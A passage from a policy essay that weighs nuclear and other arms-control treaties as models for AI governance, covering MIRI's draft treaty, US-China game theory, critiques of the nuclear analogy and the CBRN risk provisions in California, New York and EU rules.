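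This rule would work only if the United States, China and the chip-making countries all joined. Without China, it would closely resemble the American export controls that China is already trying to escape, and without the United States, it would deny the treaty's opponents very little.

The draft's most radical article, on "Protective Actions", would let a party sabotage a project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres if credible evidence showed that the project was building superintelligence or was about to start. The party would normally have to try sanctions and the Security Council first, publish its reasons and stop once the threat was gone. Other parties could not treat a justified attack as aggression. The council would review each action afterwards.

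MIRI argues that countries already carry out such attacks, citing the Stuxnet computer virus, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the 2025 air strikes on Iran. It says clear rules would strengthen deterrence and limit abuse. But the NPT does not authorise such attacks. The UN Charter recognises self-defence when "an armed attack occurs", and the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981. The Charter also overrides other treaties, so MIRI's draft treaty could not make an otherwise illegal attack lawful, and countries that had not signed it would keep their right to object and fight back.

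The threat would also be least believable against the United States, China and Russia, where it would matter most. A small country with a secret data centre might expect an air strike, but few leaders would risk nuclear war by bombing one in those three countries. The drafters acknowledge that gathering chips at a few declared sites makes them easier to destroy, as Iran's two enrichment sites were. A government that feared an attack might therefore hide its chips instead of declaring them.

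The draft would also revive the dispute over the veto. The five permanent members of the Security Council would have seats but no veto, so a simple majority could send inspectors into American or Chinese laboratories. The Soviet Union rejected that kind of vote in 1946, and neither the United States nor China has shown any sign of accepting it now.

MIRI does not claim that governments are ready. Another of its proposals, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), describes a staged approach that starts with transparency and confidence-building because the political will for a full agreement does not yet exist. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) likewise sets out how governments could pause large training runs but does not assume that they want to. Such plans do not give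 governments a reason to sign, but they could save months of drafting if a crisis changed leaders' minds.

### Would restraint be rational?

Dodge and Hochberg expect China to exploit any agreement. They argue that American courts and agencies would enforce a treaty while the Chinese Communist Party made sure its own side ignored it. They also think that China wants controls because it is behind in models and chips, and that a slowdown would hold back the United States while China secretly sped up. They compare this with Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet behaviour during the Cold War.

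The Soviet record supports them only in part. The Soviet Union cheated massively on the BWC, which had no inspectors. The two superpowers destroyed 2,692 missiles under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which had intrusive inspections. Those inspections ended in 2001, and the United States later concluded that Russia had begun testing a banned missile in 2008. So distrust of a rival is a strong argument against an unverified promise but a weaker one against a treaty with inspectors. Dodge and Hochberg reply that verification is almost impossible for AI, which is close to the truth for small hidden data centres but too sweeping for large ones.

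Their point about relative advantage is harder to answer. Even if China complied fully, it could keep improving its AI until it reached the cap, while American companies already at the cap could not advance. A verified limit would therefore erase the American lead even if nobody cheated. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how much the lead matters and how long it would last without a treaty.

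Martin and Kelly reach the opposite conclusion in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026), arguing that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they add that outsiders could verify and independently audit limits on development.

A simple example with invented numbers shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 points to each country, a race is worth 2, and a country gets 0 if it holds back while the other races. The result then depends on how many points a country gets if it races while the other holds back.

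If China and the United States each get 4 when both hold back on AI and 2 when both race, while a country that races alone gets 5 and leaves the other with less than 2, then each does better by racing whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 2 instead of 4. China-US Focus uses this model, the prisoner's dilemma, to describe AI relations between the two countries.

If racing alone is worth only 3, perhaps because the winner might lose control of its own system, the situation becomes a stag hunt, in which each country prefers to hold back if it expects the other to. If the other holds back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so restraint is better when *p* is above two-thirds. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that AI competition looks more like this game than like a race, because both countries gain from trade and from avoiding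 dangerous mistakes.

Inspections can make restraint rational even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose inspectors have a probability *d* of catching a cheat early enough for the other country to resume racing. Cheating is then worth 5 − 3*d* points, which is less than the 4 points from mutual restraint if *d* is above one-third. But if racing alone were worth 20 points instead of 5, the inspectors would have to succeed about 89% of the time.

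Martin and Kelly's conclusion therefore holds if leaders think winning the race would be dangerous or not very valuable. Dodge and Hochberg assume the winner would gain lasting power over the world order. Game theory cannot settle which view is right, because the disagreement is about what advanced AI will do.

Other proposals rely less on goodwill. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that would not depend on trust. Salib proposes that the United States threaten to restrict trade with China to encourage a mutual agreement. The threat could help if China expected a fair deal, but it would give China no reason to sign if the restrictions seemed likely to continue anyway.

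### Where governments stand

In his article for CEPA, James Lewis sets three conditions for an AI agreement. Leaders must see the threat the same way, they must agree that they need to address it, and the number of participants must stay small.

Shared fear of AI is growing but uneven. Lewis notes that American and Soviet leaders remembered the Second World War and had lived through the Cuban missile crisis, and AI has caused nothing comparable. Still, worries about catastrophic risk put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan 2026) lists AI among the topics of Xi's White House visit in September 2026. The same month, the Associated Press reported that Trump had called fears of AI destroying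 humanity a "hoax".

The United States has mostly put speed first. Vice President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", and the administration's plan that July was about winning a race. President Trump's tone softened in the autumn of 2026. Reuters reported in early November that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. But on 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". A binding cap on training is hard to reconcile with that position.

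China presents itself as the supporter of international rules. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang announced a global plan for governing AI and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Dodge and Hochberg see this as an attempt to write the rules in China's favour. Lewis thinks China is worried about AI weapons but believes it can manage the risk without pausing development. He also warns that in past arms talks China proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. Supporting a new organisation demands much less of China than accepting inspectors would, so its proposal is weak evidence of whether it would accept a cap.

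Russia's official position is less clear. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy, said in Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026) that an IAEA for AI was unlikely and that verifying a comprehensive ban was technically almost impossible. His view is not government policy. Russia has no leading AI company, but it could veto any enforcement through the Security Council.

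Britain is the state most openly in favour of an agreement. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office published Andy Burnham's call for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The compact would be easier to sign but less useful against a race because it would not require the United States or China to stop training larger models. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) similarly argues that the United States can benefit from cooperating with China on AI safety without slowing its own development.

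Lewis would object to starting with the G20 or the UN, because every extra participant makes agreement harder. He would also keep companies from taking part as equals. Small countries have good reason to resent being left out, but the NPT was negotiated in roughly the order he recommends. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts that dealt mainly with stopping the spread of weapons. Other countries then used the months before the signing to win stronger promises on peaceful technology and disarmament.

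## Does the comparison help or distort AI policy?

Governments can use the weapons treaties as templates for AI, copying their inspectors, lists and thresholds. They can also draw ideas and warnings from the treaties' history without copying anything. The Baruch Plan is a poor template because it failed, but it is a useful warning against offering a rival a deal that would permanently keep the rival at a disadvantage.

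AI differs from uranium in ways that give policymakers good reason not to copy the NPT's safeguards, but much less reason to ignore how those safeguards failed in Iraq.

### How scholars use the comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched academic databases and the web for English-language papers and reports, then checked their reference lists for more. Each work had to focus on AI risk or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain. Hatz excluded works that did not examine a nuclear case or theory closely enough, made no recommendations about AI, or only proposed extending existing law to particular uses such as AI-enabled weapons.

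The works cover four problem areas:

- **The early years of a powerful technology.** One study examines the physicist Leó Szilárd's attempts to keep research on nuclear fission secret before the bomb existed, which had limited or ambiguous success.
- **International security.** One model combines a nuclear arms race with a race for patents. It suggests that spending on safety can increase risk by encouraging developers to release immature systems sooner.
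- **International institutions and agreements.** Many works discuss an "IAEA for AI", and most of them stress its limits.
- **Domestic safety rules.** Some works borrow from nuclear power regulation, for example by requiring developers to show that risks are below a set level, or from the insurance and liability rules for reactor accidents.

Hatz's main finding is that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. It supplies concepts, helps people avoid past mistakes and makes bold proposals easier to discuss. For example, the philosopher Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb. He concluded that AI developers should not put off safety work in the hope that secrecy will give them time for it later.

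Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors adapted "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" from mutual assured destruction, under which each nuclear power avoids attacking because the other could destroy it in return. In their version, each country avoids trying to dominate through superintelligent AI because rivals could sabotage the attempt. The borrowed term makes the idea easy to grasp, but it can hide an important difference. A nuclear attack is hard to miss and the victim can retaliate afterward, whereas a country deterring an AI project would have to discover the project before it succeeded.

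Hatz's review shows how scholars use the analogy, but not whether it has led governments to make better decisions. The review covers works that already use the analogy. Scholars who found nuclear history useless had little reason to write a paper about its lessons, and Hatz's criteria probably excluded most short critiques. The review also has no comparison group, and someone who had started from aviation or banking might have reached the same ideas, or better ones.

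### False hopes of control

AI Frontiers argues that the nuclear comparison inflates expectations of how well governments can stop AI models from spreading. It gives the example of Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, who was asked whether he worried about ending up like Robert Oppenheimer. He called for an international institution and cited the IAEA as a guide.

False confidence in controls on who has AI models could leave countries less safe. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan warn that one technical breakthrough could undermine these controls by making models much cheaper to train. The damage would be greater if governments had relied on them and neglected other defences.

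Anyone who has studied the nuclear record should be less likely to make this mistake, since that record includes the failures in Iraq and North Korea. Röhrlich adds that the shock of Hiroshima did not simply convince world leaders that they had to stop the bomb from spreading. The charge is therefore stronger against slogans than against detailed studies. But slogans such as "an IAEA for AI", which leave out the agency's failures, reach far more people.

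Critics of the comparison can idealise nuclear control too. In its 2023 commentary, Chatham House called the IAEA's safeguards "extraordinarily successful", with Iraq in the late 1980s as the exception. That makes AI look harder to control than nuclear weapons. But nuclear controls only delayed some programmes and missed others, so the difference is smaller than Chatham House's description suggests.

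### Weapons and everyday harms

In their Chatham House commentary, Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis saw no hard scientific evidence that AI posed an existential risk, and argued that hypothetical fears were drawing public attention away from known harms, especially to ethnic minorities and people in developing countries. They accepted that governments should consider the larger risks step by step as evidence accumulated, but warned that controlling AI too quickly could also do harm.

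AI Frontiers is more concerned with neglected economic benefits. Its argument presumably would not support every new rule on everyday harms, so the two critiques would shift attention in different directions.

The evidence that AI can help people make weapons has grown since 2023, notably with the computer-based trial by Zhang and colleagues. This weakens the claim that the danger is purely hypothetical, though it is not evidence about the risk of human extinction.

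It also partly answers a point in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). Narayanan and Kapoor argue there that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because information about biological weapons is already online, and that controls on dangerous materials work regardless of how an attacker learned to use them. They are right about the controls, but a model can also diagnose a user's particular mistake, which a web page usually cannot.

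Lawmakers have been able to address both weapons risks and everyday harms. The law firm Fisher Phillips notes in *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* that most state AI laws and proposals concern matters such as bias and discrimination, and it treats New York's law on catastrophic risk as an exception. In the autumn of 2025, California passed one law on catastrophic risk and another that requires operators of companion chatbots to have a plan for users who express suicidal thoughts.

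Attention within a single regulator or company is more limited. When the EU was drafting its code of practice for advanced models, Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* warned that work on the draft's main risk categories could leave too few resources for risks with better evidence behind them. This is plausible, because someone who spends a month testing a model's knowledge of nerve agents cannot spend that month testing for discrimination. But nobody appears to have measured how much effort has shifted.

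### Secrecy and concentrated power

Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest objection is to non-proliferation as a goal for AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that limiting powerful AI to a few companies would reduce competition and create single points of failure. If thousands of products relied on the same model, an attacker who found one flaw could exploit it in all of them, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Outside researchers would also lose the close access to leading models that safety research requires.

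They prefer resilience, which means reducing the damage from attacks and accidents wherever they start. They recommend early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, better defensive software and wide access to AI for defenders. They accept that some of these measures, especially publishing powerful models, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. But they don't think such a system is a useful basis for policy, and they think a compromise between the two approaches would probably fail.

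Their later essay cites encryption as a precedent. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption programs and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer under the Arms Export Control Act. Courts and officials later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. If the restrictions had lasted, the effort to keep encryption from criminals would have deprived the public of a valuable defence.

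Kapoor and Narayanan therefore want a higher burden of proof for rules that apply before harm has occurred, restrict people who are not directly responsible for it, or bypass normal lawmaking. They also ask supporters of controls to say where they would stop. A government that begins by testing models might later license each release, ban published weights and restrict where researchers can work.

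The charge of concentrating power applies much more to the NPT, which privileges five states, than to the BWC or the CWC. Nuclear history also contains good arguments against secrecy. Ord found that secrecy did not keep Soviet scientists far behind, and others in Hatz's review concluded that it damaged decision-making and the trust that cooperation requires.

The cost of training has also concentrated frontier AI in a few companies, even without a treaty. Non-proliferation rules could increase this concentration, but removing them would not let a university train a frontier model.

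Kapoor and Narayanan concede that resilience requires Congress, several agencies and many private bodies to act together, which the US government does badly. The president can restrict a few companies much more quickly. Still, some of Kapoor and Narayanan's proposed measures, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, would be worthwhile under almost any AI policy, so governments can adopt them before settling the larger argument.

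The comparison can also increase rivalry between states. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, writes that leaders often describe AI as an arms race in which whoever falls behind will lose great-power status. This framing encourages them to compete harder and take more risks. According to Hatz, scholars mostly reject the arms-race label for AI as a whole because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a specific weapon.

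Cold War history also offers ways to reduce rivalry. McNamara recommends a strategy called GRIT, in which one power makes a voluntary concession and keeps pressing the others to match it. He thinks the EU is the most likely to try this with AI. Starting there would be safe but probably ineffective, because the United States and China have little reason to match a concession from a competitor that is already behind.

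### Other models for AI

The last criticism is that nuclear-style proposals take time and energy from more practical ones. AI Frontiers favours building on organisations and agreements that manage widely available technologies, including the Law of the Sea convention. Chatham House suggests several models for governing AI, including past attempts to regulate human gene editing and the EU laboratory that deals with genetically modified food.

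| Model | What it could offer | Main weakness for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Staged release, with audits and risk assessments | Covers one country |
| International Civil Aviation Organization | Common safety standards that national regulators apply | Depends on governments wanting to comply |
| International Telecommunication Union | Technical rules that governments revise at regular conferences | The conferences are usually three or four years apart |
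| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | A shared assessment of the evidence | Makes no rules |
| Law of the Sea convention | Rules for shared spaces, with ways to settle disputes | Took nine years to negotiate, and the United States never joined |

Bodies like the FDA would suit many AI problems better than a weapons treaty would. A hospital that buys diagnostic software, for example, needs such a regulator because its main worry is whether the product works. But an agreement to limit frontier AI would require catching governments that hide forbidden projects, and that is not the main job of any of these bodies.

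An FDA for AI might also be stricter than its supporters expect. The FDA can keep a new drug off the market until its maker shows that the drug is safe and effective. A similar rule for AI models would be a licensing system, and Narayanan and Kapoor count licences to build or distribute powerful AI as non-proliferation. A government can reject the nuclear comparison and still adopt the kind of control that the comparison's critics dislike.

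Governments can also combine institutional models, as several works in Hatz's review do, along with the certification scheme by Trager and colleagues. Pursuing an "IAEA for AI" does take time that could go to other policy work, but it has taken little so far, since no such agency exists and most of the work has been papers and speeches.

### Weapons in AI laws

The comparison's clearest effect on AI policy is that Californian and New York law and the EU's code of practice now list chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) harm as a risk.

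California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (*California SB 53 September 2025*, AGORA database of AI laws, 2025). The model must do so by giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon, by committing a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

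The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026.

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the EU code that covers the most advanced models. Companies can choose to follow the code to comply with the EU's AI Act.

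| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons risk | Expert-level help with a CBRN weapon | The same | Enabling CBRN attacks or accidents |
| Other named risks | Cyberattacks and serious crimes without human oversight; loss of control | The same | Loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation |
| Minimum harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | The same | No fixed figure |
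| Deadline for reporting an incident | Usually 15 days | Usually 72 hours | Depends on the harm |
| Publication | Safety framework and model reports, with redactions | The same | Summaries, in limited cases |

Companies used these categories before lawmakers did. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks an industry practice, though not all reported enough. Anthropic's first framework, from 2023, covered CBRN weapons. OpenAI's 2025 framework made biological and chemical risks one of its main categories but put nuclear and radiological risks in a lower tier for further research.

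OpenAI's division makes technical sense because good advice helps someone who wants to grow a pathogen more than someone who wants a nuclear bomb but has no enriched uranium. The terms "CBRN" and "weapons of mass destruction" both obscure this difference.

These laws borrow the treaties' list of weapons but have no international inspectors, material accounts or permitted arsenals. Lawmakers also had a reason to name these weapons apart from any analogy. The California State Senate's press release on SB 53 quoted an expert report that found growing evidence that AI models could help novices with CBRN weapons. So it is hard to say how much of the wording came from the comparison and how much from that evidence.

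### What the weapons category made easier

The weapons category gave lawmakers a harm that almost nobody defends. People disagree about what counts as a biased decision or too much market power, but hardly anyone thinks a company should help a terrorist make nerve gas. Governments already employed experts on these weapons, who could help design tests.

Naming CBRN weapons in a bill did not guarantee that it would become law. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, also named them, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and to be able to shut their models down. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, some scholars opposed the bill because they thought the government was exceeding its authority on unconvincing evidence. A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure.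 The lighter duties probably mattered more to SB 53's success than the list of weapons.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes the law for not requiring developers to reduce catastrophic risks. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it applies safeguards, but the company decides what the framework promises. New York can fine a company that breaks its own framework up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A company can therefore limit its risk of penalties under either law by promising little in its framework.

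The EU code is stricter, because companies that sign it agree to release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They still define "acceptable" themselves, but must do so in advance. CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, considers the code far more rigorous than companies' practices at the time. It cites a study in which fewer than half of the companies reported substantial testing for dangers such as biological terrorism or cyberterrorism, so naming a risk in a framework had not ensured that companies tested for it.

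### What the laws leave out

The American definitions fit a disaster better than harm that accumulates slowly. If a chatbot contributed to a hundred deaths in a hundred separate incidents, none of those incidents would meet the threshold of more than 50 people in a "single incident". Discrimination, fraud against individuals and job losses also fall outside the definitions, though other laws may cover them.

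Some weapons risks fall outside it too:

- **Specialised models.** Both laws cover only models that developers trained on broad data and designed for general use, above the 10^26 FLOP threshold. A model trained only to design toxic molecules would escape, however dangerous it was.
- **Government work.** The definition excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", so it would probably not cover a military project.
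- **Public information.** A risk does not count if it comes from information that is available in similar form from a source other than an AI model. This resembles a test of uplift, but a court might struggle to apply it when a model's main contribution is to combine public facts into a usable plan.
- **Failed attempts.** Developers must report harm that results from a catastrophic risk. They would probably not have to report a user they stopped before any harm occurred, such as the researchers whose accounts Anthropic closed.

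These laws omit failed attempts, which is a serious gap because regulators could learn from them before anyone died. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses for this reason, so borrowing their rule would improve the laws' weapons provisions.

The EU code is broader. Companies must also consider risks beyond the four it names, and its examples include privacy, discrimination, public mental health and concentration of power. But CSET notes that companies must always assess the four named risks, while they have to identify any others themselves. A company with limited time will probably work hardest on those four.

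Under these laws, safety can also justify secrecy. California and New York let companies redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and both states exempt incident reports from public records laws. Some of this secrecy is necessary, since a detailed account of how a model helped design a pathogen could help the next attacker. Companies must explain redactions where they safely can and keep the full text for five years. Even so, outsiders will find it hardest to check claims about the risks the laws treat as most serious.

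### Does the comparison change public opinion?

No published survey experiment appears to have tested how comparing AI with weapons of mass destruction affects support for regulation. Experiments on other descriptions of AI suggest that wording can matter.

In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues compared two descriptions of AI in a nationally representative American survey. People who read about AI as social progress supported it more than those who read about it as a Pandora's box. Pictures, including menacing AIs from films, had no effect by themselves but changed the effect of the text.

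In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested messages about AI's environmental effects on 2,142 Americans. Positive messages reduced support for regulation and increased support for subsidies. Comparing AI to weapons might also affect people's policy preferences. It could increase support for regulation, but people frightened of a foreign weapon might instead want their own country to build AI faster.

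An experiment described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* came closer to answering that question. Researchers randomly assigned Americans to read different arguments about an AI arms race with China, and concluded that warnings about such a race need to explain the policy trade-offs. The experiment tested arguments about rivalry, not a comparison with weapons treaties.

In an informal experiment on the forum LessWrong, *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, some participants read a scenario in which advisers urged them to order a military strike against a possible existential threat. On average, they estimated a 48% chance that the United States and China would agree within 100 years not to use AI to develop biological or chemical weapons, compared with 39% among people who had not read the scenario. But 38% of those who read it authorised the strike. The combined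 result for four questions was only modestly strong (P = 0.040), and predicting that countries will cooperate is different from wanting them to.

Researchers could test the effect of the nuclear comparison directly with a simple experiment. They could describe the same AI risk to three groups, comparing it with nuclear weapons for one, with aircraft safety for another, and with nothing for the third. They could then ask separate questions about inspections, bans, secrecy and military spending, because the nuclear comparison might increase support for all four.
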